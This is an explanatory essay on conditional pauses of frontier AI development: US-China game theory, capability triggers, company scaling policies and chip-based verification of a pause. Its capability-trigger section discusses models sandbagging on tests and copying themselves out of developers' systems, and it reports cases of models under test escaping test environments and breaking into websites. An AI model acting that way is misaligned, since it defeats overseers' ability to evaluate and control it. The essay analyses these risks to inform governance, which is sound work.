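# Conditional pauses of frontier AI development and the order in which restrictions are applied

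## What a conditional pause is and why it is proposed

A conditional pause is a promise to stop or slow the development of the most capable AI systems for as long as a stated condition holds. In most proposals, one country stops training stronger models if its rival verifiably stops too, and may start again if the rival does. In practice, the two countries are the United States and China, where the main developers are based. Some AI companies have attached similar conditions to their own promises. The US government already restricts the sale of AI chips to China, and companies already restrict who may use some of their models, so anyone designing a pause also has to decide whether such restrictions should come before it, with it or after it.

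"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. In March 2023 the frontier was roughly GPT-4, and by the autumn of 2026 it was roughly GPT-6 Astra, both made by the American company OpenAI. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that training Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips in one Texas data centre. Very few organisations can train a model on that scale, and none can do it without being noticed, which is a large part of why anyone thinks a pause between rivals is feasible.

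### What stops, and for whom

A pause stops the training of models above some threshold, while pacing only slows it down. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called in September 2026 for the industry to "pace the frontier", they meant, according to Nautilus, training new models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. Verifying a pause also takes different evidence from verifying pacing. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, which builds verification hardware and so has an interest in demand for it, lists claims that a developer might one day be able to prove to outsiders. One is that a given set of chips is only running existing models and not training new ones, which is roughly what a pause requires. Another is that training is following agreed code and data, which would suit pacing, but the code and data would first have to be agreed on. A full stop costs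 more than pacing but is probably easier to define and check.

Discussions of pauses also tend to conflate who stops with whether the pause depends on what others do. A unilateral pause is one that a single party undertakes alone, while an unconditional pause takes effect whatever others do. A pause is often both, but not always. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter calling on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything stronger than GPT-4. The letter set no condition but was addressed to every lab, so the pause it called for was unconditional without being unilateral. In November 2026 the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wrote that Congress must urgently pause advanced AI development and could not wait until 2027, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Congress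 can bind American labs far more easily than Chinese ones, so in practice her demand comes close to a unilateral pause.

In a conditional pause, the United States and China would each stop frontier AI development, provided each could be confident that the other was pausing. Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday belong to a group of more than two dozen researchers who published a working paper on a ten-year pause in October 2026. Holliday told Nautilus that the United States could stop alone for a while, and that this might get China interested, but the group studied only the case in which both governments want a conditional pause.

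It also matters what the parties give up, because "giving up the most dangerous capability" can mean at least three very different sacrifices.

- **Stopping the training of stronger models.** Existing models stay in use and keep earning money. This is the least costly version and the quickest to undo, since the chips are still in their racks.
- **Giving up the hardware.** This is the October group's plan, which they call "hardwired". Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. Governments would have to register and monitor the training chips already in existence while the new ones came into production. A government that changed its mind would need to rebuild its stock of training chips, so a reversal would be slow.
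- **Withdrawing a finished model.** Here a party loses something it already has. But a model is a file of numbers, and one hidden copy is enough to bring it back, so the other side has little reason to believe in a withdrawal unless it can somehow check for copies.

A pause that only stops training lets the leader keep its better models, so the trailing side agrees to stay behind for as long as the pause lasts. If the leader withdraws its best model, it gives up part of its lead. A trailing party could reasonably refuse the first deal and accept the second.

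Access controls, unlike all of these, limit what somebody else can obtain. Chip controls limit who may buy AI chips and the tools for making them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier processor, is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get, and only under licence. Model access limits restrict who may use, copy or learn from a model. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, Axios reported. A government or company can impose either kind of control without its rival's cooperation, which a reciprocal pause requires.

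### Why attach a condition

Suppose each government can either stop frontier development or continue it. There are four possible outcomes.

| | China stops | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **The US stops** | Both avoid the dangers of a race, and neither gains on the other | China catches up and perhaps overtakes: the worst outcome for the US |
| **The US continues** | The US pulls further ahead: the worst outcome for China | A race: both run the risks, but neither has stood still alone |

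Two governments may both prefer stopping together to racing, but each may consider stopping alone the worst outcome. If neither can see what the other is doing, stopping risks that outcome and continuing does not. Both may well continue out of fear that the other will, and end up in the race they wanted to avoid, even if neither is aggressive.

How a government ranks the remaining outcome, in which it races ahead while its rival stops, determines which game it is in. If it prefers stopping together, it is in what game theorists call an assurance game (or stag hunt), and it lacks only confidence that its rival will stop too. If it prefers racing ahead alone to every other outcome, it is in a prisoner's dilemma and would be tempted to cheat even if it were certain that its rival had stopped.

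A reciprocal condition, "We stop for as long as you stop", helps in both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma. It rules out the two outcomes in which only one side stops, at least once each side can observe the other, because a party that resumes training starts a race instead of gaining an uncontested lead. Verification only has to reassure the parties in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma it has to catch a determined cheater early enough that the head start is not worth having. Fithian seems to have something like the assurance game in mind. He told Nautilus that his group does not assume the two governments trust each other, only that each wants to pause if it can verify that the other is pausing. He added that a deal is hard to make when you cannot prove that you are keeping it.

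The condition gives the other side a veto over the pause. If China never stops, or stops in a way that nobody can confirm, an American conditional pause never takes effect, however dangerous the models become. Someone who thinks a developer's own systems are a greater danger than falling behind a rival has a decent reason to prefer an unconditional pause.

A more basic difficulty is that the argument assumes both governments prefer a joint stop to a race. A government that believes it is winning, and that winning is worth the risk, has no use for a conditional pause, and no inspection scheme will change its mind. The October group takes the preference for a joint stop as given, describing a scenario in which both governments have come to see a pause as in their interest. Holliday thought political willingness was possibly the hardest part of the plan. The events of 2026 are mostly evidence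 about whether the governments have this preference.

### The position in late 2026

Pressure to slow down came largely from inside the companies. In June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a verifiable option to pause. On 28 July employees of the major AI developers published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Amodo, the signatories asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported three steps in it: outside evaluators embedded in the labs, coordination on pace within the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. This is roughly consistent with the table, since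 a company can let in an evaluator without waiting for anyone, but fears slowing down alone.

President Trump has mostly refused. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and "anything to control or stifle" it, VOA reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China, said the same week that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. Neither man seems to be waiting only for proof that China would stop.

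DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that several prominent Chinese experts also argued against slowing down, at a forum in Hong Kong after Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had published new appeals for caution on 30 November. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, put development first and wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. These experts are advisers and academics, not the government. They were still open to working with the United States on safety.

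The US and Chinese governments have agreed to hold talks on AI. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), from Chinese state television, traces the talks to a 2023 summit in San Francisco, a first intergovernmental meeting in Geneva in May 2024, and a November 2024 statement that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held another round, which China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed on a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and on a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents.

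The two accounts of that summit overlap but differ in emphasis. The American account, quoted in War on the Rocks (2026), an outlet on security affairs, uses Trump's preferred term "super intelligence" and lists the dialogue and the channel. The Chinese account refers to jointly preventing misuse and states that "AI must be kept under human control". Days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered a question about whether a bilateral dialogue was enough for governing AI worldwide. He said that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

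Neither the dialogue nor the channel restricts anyone's AI development or comes with verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other, like the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. That seems right, and it makes them very different from a conditional pause, which needs both an obligation and a way of checking it. A hotline could still be useful if, for example, American AI agents broke into a Chinese system and Beijing had to determine whether the attack was deliberate. It is unclear whether the channel works yet. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told Chinese television that, as far as he knew, it was already running. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, written on the eve of the Shenzhen summit, described the hotline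 as an idea that the two leaders would try to bring closer to completion, and quoted an investor who asked what would count as an incident and who would staff each end.

Meanwhile, the US tightened its chip controls. On 12 November, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports. Four days later, the US Commerce Department further limited Chinese access to chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

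Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead on an AI's decision alone, but no written statement contained this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's account and Xinhua's report, in which Xi said that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's readout did not mention specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

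On 20 November Trump went further and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change of tone, since he had argued that regulation would help China win. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the exchange, due by November, for the 27th. Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (24 November 2026), still described it as set for that month. It is unclear whether the delegations met, so no result can yet be credited to the exchange. Bessent's expectations for the talks were modest: comparing methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command.

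## What sets a pause off: the forms of condition

A conditional pause obliges the parties to stop only once its condition holds, so much of the negotiation would be about that condition. Proposals so far use four kinds of condition: a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, governments see warning signs they agreed on beforehand, the other side stops, or enough parties sign up. In each case it matters who decides that the condition holds, and how someone who wants to keep going, or wants a rival to stop, could improperly influence that decision.

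### Capability triggers

A capability trigger makes the pause depend on what a model can do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay deployment or development if they are not ready. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise a malicious amateur well enough to give them a substantial chance of building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and would have to secure the model's files well enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could not do both should not even store the model, so it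 would probably have to pause once there were signs that the ability was getting close.

The pause is therefore a fallback, and a developer whose safeguards are always ready never has to stop. This made the commitments easier to sign, both for people who expected dangerous models very soon and for people who expected none for decades, since the latter thought a commitment would require little beyond testing. Karnofsky (2024) followed up with a paper on which abilities could serve as triggers.

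The developer usually judges whether its own model has the ability, which is hard to do even honestly. In the ideal test, two groups of amateurs would try to build and release the weapon, one with the model's help and one without, but nobody can run such a test. Researchers can substitute safer laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these are slow and expensive, so most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these is probably not dangerous, but a high score does not establish that a model is dangerous. A developer can leave a buffer by requiring the safeguards once tests suggest that the ability is near. But if a result is doubtful, people who work for a very expensive project must then either halt it or find a reason to discount the result.

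By mid-2024 three companies had published policies along these lines. OpenAI would continue developing a model only if it scored "high" or lower after safeguards, on a scale that ended in "critical". Anthropic promised to pause deployment and development as needed to keep its safety commitments. Google DeepMind's promise was much weaker, because it allowed the company to add other precautions, such as better early-warning tests, instead of pausing deployment or development.

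Anthropic's triggers became vaguer as its models got closer to them. Its first policy specified tests in advance and required a sixfold safety margin in scale. It dropped both in October 2024, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. It also conceded that some earlier tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out confidently and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published a new policy without the old commitment to pause.

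OpenAI's "critical" level used to mean that development had to stop. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had put GPT-6 Astra at that level for cybersecurity, and the company released the model with limits on access. Under the 2024 rule, OpenAI scored models after applying safeguards, so that rule might also have allowed the release.

People also forget old triggers. Someone writing an if-then commitment in 2020 might well have listed deceptive behaviour by a model as a reason to stop. Models have since arguably shown such behaviour, and development has continued.

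An if-then commitment stops only the developer that made it. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a scheme in which one failed test would stop every frontier developer:

1. Someone tests each frontier model for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
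4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the danger threshold.

The scheme could run in four ways, with a different judge in each.

| Version | Who judges | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer, under public pressure | Run the tests so that the model stays below the threshold |
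| Contract between developers | A hired tester, while the developers police each other | Pay the penalty and carry on |
| One auditor for all | The auditor | Switch to a more lenient auditor, once there are several |
| Legal duty | A regulator, advised by an auditor | Fight the order in court |

Alaga and Schuett found the shared auditor particularly promising as a compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. But I expect a single auditor would be hard to keep.

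Auditing is profitable, and if new firms enter the market, developers will tend to choose the most lenient auditor. A developer that has fallen behind may instead want to cheat to trigger a pause, so that it can catch up. Alaga and Schuett's scheme, which remains a proposal, leaves open which models are "similar" enough to stop. They also warned that an agreement between competitors to stop work might break antitrust law.

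Capability triggers also assume that a model will show what it can do. A model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might also copy itself out of the developer's systems during training, before anyone has tested the finished version. Defenders of conditional pauses replied in 2023 that both feats are extremely difficult, and harder than the tasks that would set off a sensible trigger. For example, if the trigger were passing 10 out of 12 tasks needed to copy itself and survive on its own, a model would almost certainly pass ten before it could fool its testers or escape, so the pause would come in time.

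This reply depends on abilities growing fairly gradually. If they can jump, the trigger has to be set much lower, and its defenders have to explain why current models have not already met it. The reply also looks weaker after 2026. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that since July Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all disclosed cases of models under test doing things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, and that some got onto the internet and broke into websites. These cases fall well short of a model stealing its own files or hiding an ability. But models have got out of test environments while development continued, so the margin for error is probably thinner than the reply assumed.

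An unconditional pause leaves a larger safety margin and offers fewer ways to manipulate it. The argument for waiting for a trigger is that safety researchers can study more capable models first, and that more people will support a pause once the danger is easier to see. Which is better depends largely on how much warning the tests give.

### Warning signs agreed between governments

Governments could also act on earlier signals than a failed test. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries do not need to agree on privacy, censorship or military AI, because neither benefits from losing control of a system that can copy itself or enable a biological attack. Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who has worked on international efforts against money laundering, wants them to agree in advance on warning signs, and on which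 development steps slow down or stop when the signs appear. Her candidates are:

- rapid growth in how much AI research AI systems do on their own;
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities;
- unusual increases in computing power;
- development practices that make it much harder for humans to see what AI systems are doing.

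Most of these conditions are visible only from inside a company. The United States might notice a new data centre in China, but it could not easily tell how much of a Chinese lab's research was being done by AI systems, and a lab that wanted to stay below the limit could change how it measures that amount. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable and the consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

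"Rapid", "sharp" and "unusual" would also need numerical thresholds, and each government would want thresholds that its rival would reach first. It is harder to decide which countries must stop when a warning sign appears. The leading country will normally show the signs first. If only the country that shows them has to stop, the United States would probably stop while China continued, which is the outcome Washington fears most. If both have to stop, China would have to halt because of test results from California, and would reasonably want some say in the tests. It would also have an incentive to exaggerate American warning signs whenever a pause suited it. Requiring both to stop still seems more realistic, because the leader would have little reason to sign an agreement that stopped only the country showing the signs.

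The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would leave the decision to pause to public bodies. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which first appeared in Time magazine in 2024, built on the if-then commitments that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in the journal Science that year. It argued that the rules have to exist early, because another breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, might leave human-level AI a few months of training away. Under a fuller version from 2025, any model trained with more than a set amount of computation would face audits of the model itself and of its developer's security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes, most of them government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

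Computation is easier to measure than danger, but a developer can stay under a computation limit by training more efficiently or by building on an existing model. The institutes would also be judging their own countries' companies, and in a close race an American or Chinese institute would come under heavy pressure to find its own side's risks acceptable. If any one institute could order a pause, each country could stop the other at will, but if all had to agree, each could block a pause.

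### Stopping if the other side stops

With a purely reciprocal condition, the two sides do not have to agree on how dangerous any model is. Each side only has to judge whether the other has stopped, which requires some way of checking.

The wording of a condition can still prevent the pause it is meant to bring about. If each government promises to stop only after the other has, neither will. They need a common date on which both stop, and a rule that either may resume if the other does. Governments may try to manipulate the date, because a country that has just finished a large training run loses little from a short pause, while one that is halfway through loses a lot. A government may also offer to stop because it is confident that its rival will refuse, which lets it look generous without having to stop. One rough test of sincerity is whether it says in advance what evidence it would accept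 that its rival has stopped.

A pause that ends at the first suspicion of cheating is also fragile, because small error rates add up. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each month each side has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the other has resumed. The chance of getting through a year without a false alarm is 0.95 to the power of 24, or about 29 per cent. If each side has to raise its suspicion and hear the answer before it resumes, and this clears up nine false alarms in ten, each side's monthly chance of resuming by mistake falls to 0.5 per cent, and the pause has about an 89 per cent chance of lasting the year. But a real cheater gains time while the two sides talk.

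The heads of the laboratories have come close to promising to stop if their rivals did. Amodei and Altman called in September for pacing frontier development, but their calls do not commit either company to stopping its training runs if its rivals stop theirs.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The company therefore says it cannot commit unilaterally to its own recommendations for the industry, but aims to follow them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This reciprocal condition concerns safeguards, and the policy does not say what Anthropic would do if all other developers stopped.

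### Participation thresholds

With more than two parties, the pause can be set to begin once a certain number of them have joined. Suppose there are five frontier developers. Each one that stops makes the race less dangerous, which is worth 2 points to each of the five, but loses 5 points of its own business. If all five stop, each gains 10 points and loses 5, for a net gain of 5. But whatever the others do, a developer's own decision to stop gains it 2 points and loses it 5. It is therefore 3 points better off carrying on, so without a condition nobody stops.

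Now let each developer sign a pledge that takes effect only when at least four have signed.

| Others who have signed | Result for a developer that signs | Result if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 (the pledge never takes effect) | 0 |
| 3 | 4 × 2 − 5 = 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 × 2 − 5 = 5 | 4 × 2 = 8 |

Signing early is now safe, and the fourth developer gains by signing, but the fifth gets 8 points by staying out and only 5 by joining. Each developer would therefore prefer to be the one left out, so they may all wait. A threshold of five removes this temptation, because a developer that refuses gets nothing, but it also lets any one developer block the pause.

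This assumes that the developer left out does no harm to the others, but in frontier AI it might overtake them. If each of the four paused developers loses another 4 points by being overtaken, each ends up with 3 − 4 = −1, and no developer will be the fourth to sign. Only the threshold of five then works. The United States and China are in roughly this position, because each would refuse to pause without the other, however many smaller countries joined.

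The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, could take effect only once 55 parties had ratified it, including developed countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36 per cent, pulled out in 2001. The remaining developed countries accounted for about 64 per cent, so they could still meet the threshold, but only if Russia, with 17 per cent, ratified. Russia did so in November 2004, some months after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. It started because no single country had a veto, but without the largest emitter in the group and without emission limits for China.

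The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 instead lists 44 states with nuclear reactors, all of which must ratify it before it enters into force. The treaty therefore could not begin without any state likely to matter, but each of the 44 also gained a veto. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has never entered into force. Most of these states have nonetheless carried out no nuclear explosions for decades, so states can show restraint even while a treaty is blocked.

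Counting signatures is much easier than judging a model, so there is little room to dispute whether a threshold has been reached. Parties can still manipulate the process before then. A party whose signature is decisive can withhold it to win concessions, and a company could sign while an affiliate that has not signed continues the work. For an AI pause, a reasonable compromise might be to require signatures from the United States, China, and other parties that together hold a set share of the remaining frontier computing power, so that no smaller country gets a veto.

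Under a 2026 proposal, individual researchers would pledge to stop work on making models more capable for a set number of months if the number of colleagues across the frontier laboratories making the same pledge reached a threshold. The suggested laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would publish the number of pledges at each laboratory, without naming it, so that signatories could see how close the total was to the threshold.

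Whoever ran the website would have to check that signatories worked at the laboratories without exposing them to their employers. Fake pledges could set off the walkout too early, and real ones could lapse as people changed jobs. Some signatories would also risk more than others. A foreign researcher in the United States who lost a job might have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor, and researchers in China could face worse than dismissal. The second tier of companies was only a few months behind the leaders, so a walkout that didn't include them would not slow frontier development for long. The person who proposed the pledge could not run it and was looking for someone who could.

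### Conditions in company policies

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this requirement with three commitments that depend on competitors.

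- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.
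- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Unlike "we stop if you stop", the first of these requires no promise from a rival, but the rival's progress determines how long the delay can last. Suppose Anthropic has such a model in January and clear evidence that no competitor will have one before September. It has to hold back until it can make the safety argument. If a rival speeds up in May and expects to finish in June, Anthropic's lead may no longer be significant. In that case the commitment lapses, whether or not the model has become any safer. The clause gives no minimum number of months for a significant lead.

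Neither of the first two commitments requires a delay if several companies are close together and even one of them is careless, because Anthropic is then not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all safe. That situation is probably the most dangerous kind of race. The second commitment in effect has a participation threshold of 100 per cent, like the test-ban treaty, so a single reckless competitor in any country can prevent it from applying.

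Anthropic judges this itself, and admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Because the first two commitments require "clear" or "strong" evidence, uncertainty usually means no delay is required. The condition also depends on the definition of "highly capable," which in February was roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. AI systems could therefore do much of the research without triggering the condition.

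People disagree about whether version 3.0 broke a promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author had pushed for the change, points out that the old policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It also concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy as a binding unilateral promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic in the discussion of the post replied that if the policy depended on other companies, Anthropic could simply have said so in it. The critic seems to be right about the wording, because a condition lets competitors know what they would have to do to keep a promise in force, and a right to revise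 the promise does not.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used weaker competitor clauses. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework says that the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. Both clauses allow a company to weaken its safeguards when a competitor is careless, but neither commits it to pause if competitors pause.

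Anthropic has since unilaterally paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to Tahiti Infos, the pause is planned to last six weeks, until January, when Anthropic will review it and extend it if the company has not made enough progress. Amodei said the decision was not a response to any incident. The company is also moving more than 100 additional people to safety work.

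The competitor clauses do not seem to have required this delay. Since April the policy has stated that Anthropic may also pause in cases they do not cover. The delay is evidence that a company will accept some disadvantage alone, at least for a few weeks and for releases, since delaying a release sets a company back less than delaying training. But Anthropic decides when its progress is good enough, and nothing that OpenAI or a Chinese developer does would lengthen or shorten the delay under its stated terms. A firmer condition may follow, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development by that date.

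*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes principles for legislation. Among American companies, a law could close the gap between Anthropic's first two commitments because careless competitors would have to follow the rules, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to embedded evaluators in September, relying on other companies to imitate it instead of setting a condition. Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment. Amodei has long believed that good practices spread in this way. He tells new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that this happens, but objects that Anthropic has to stay near the frontier for its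 example to count, and so encourages others to race.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has carried out its promise. The value of the arrangement depends on whether the evaluator can see training runs as well as finished models, and can publish findings that the company dislikes, so announcing an evaluator would not be enough. Even if OpenAI fully matched Anthropic on evaluators, that would be weak evidence that it would match a pause, because Anthropic loses little by admitting evaluators alone but could lose its position by stopping training alone.

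## Checking that the other side has acted

A government that has promised to stop if its rival stops will have to decide whether the rival has stopped. The easiest promise to check is probably a limit on computation. Neither country would train a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, drafted an agreement of this kind. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous research but leaves today's safe applications in use. To check compliance, the coalition would locate and monitor a large share of the world's AI chips.

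Checking gets harder as the limit gets lower. If a chip roughly as fast as Nvidia's H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes 1,000 chips about a month, while a run of 10²⁶ takes 100,000 chips the same time. The lower limit stops more models, but a cheater needs far less hardware to break it. The limit also determines which chips inspectors have to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only specialised AI chips, and leaves open whether someone could break a limit with consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

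### Declaring and counting chips

Each government would start by declaring its AI chips and the data centres that hold them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the rules under Plan A, a proposed US-Chinese deal to regulate AI. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with their government and submit to inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. The post compares these rules to the American ones for medicines such as Xanax, and guesses that they would add a few per cent to the price of chips.

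A checker can then compare the number of chips the factories shipped with the number the data centres declare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, whereas a country could spread one training run over many small sites.

A country could still smuggle chips in, report working chips as scrapped, understate what its own factories make or hide chips it bought before the count began. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China had 2 million AI chips and the count missed 2 per cent of them. Those 40,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in less than a day. GPT-6 Astra probably took roughly 360 million chip-hours, which would take 40,000 chips of the same kind about a year. A count that misses a few per cent of chips would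 therefore do almost nothing to prevent small runs, but it would still be a real obstacle to matching the late-2026 frontier in secret.

Governments could start such a count with existing methods, but they would need access to the factories, including Chinese ones whose output no American company handles.

### Inspecting sites

Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes such inspections as "currently deployable", but they take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring. Video can fill some of the gaps. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), rates remote video inspection as relatively established, and as intrusive mainly during setup.

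The obvious way to cheat is to move chips between visits, or to show inspectors the same chips at two sites. This is much harder if inspectors record serial numbers and arrive at short notice. The strictest auditing that researchers have described combines surprise visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, but its designers say it is not yet feasible.

Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, for example, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, because nothing travels faster than light. This method needs new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one. It fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, because another device could then answer from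 the declared site while the chip is used elsewhere.

China may not accept American hardware for verifying compliance. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) traces Chinese scepticism to a 2025 episode in which Nvidia was rebuked after US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Human inspectors are more intrusive than a tracking chip, but the host country can see what they are doing.

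### Telling training from serving users

In most versions of a pause, existing models stay in use, so chips will still be running for legitimate reasons. An inspector standing next to them can learn almost nothing about what they are computing.

One way to check is to have each data centre account for its chip-hours. The data centre records every job, and the checker re-runs a sample to confirm the records. The data centre then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours a month. If the checker can confirm 95 per cent of them, 360,000 remain, which is about half of what a run of 10²⁴ operations takes, so two months of such gaps would be enough for one run. Across a country with a million chips, a gap of 0.1 per cent would be enough for one every month. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the country's monthly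 gap would have to reach almost 10 per cent.

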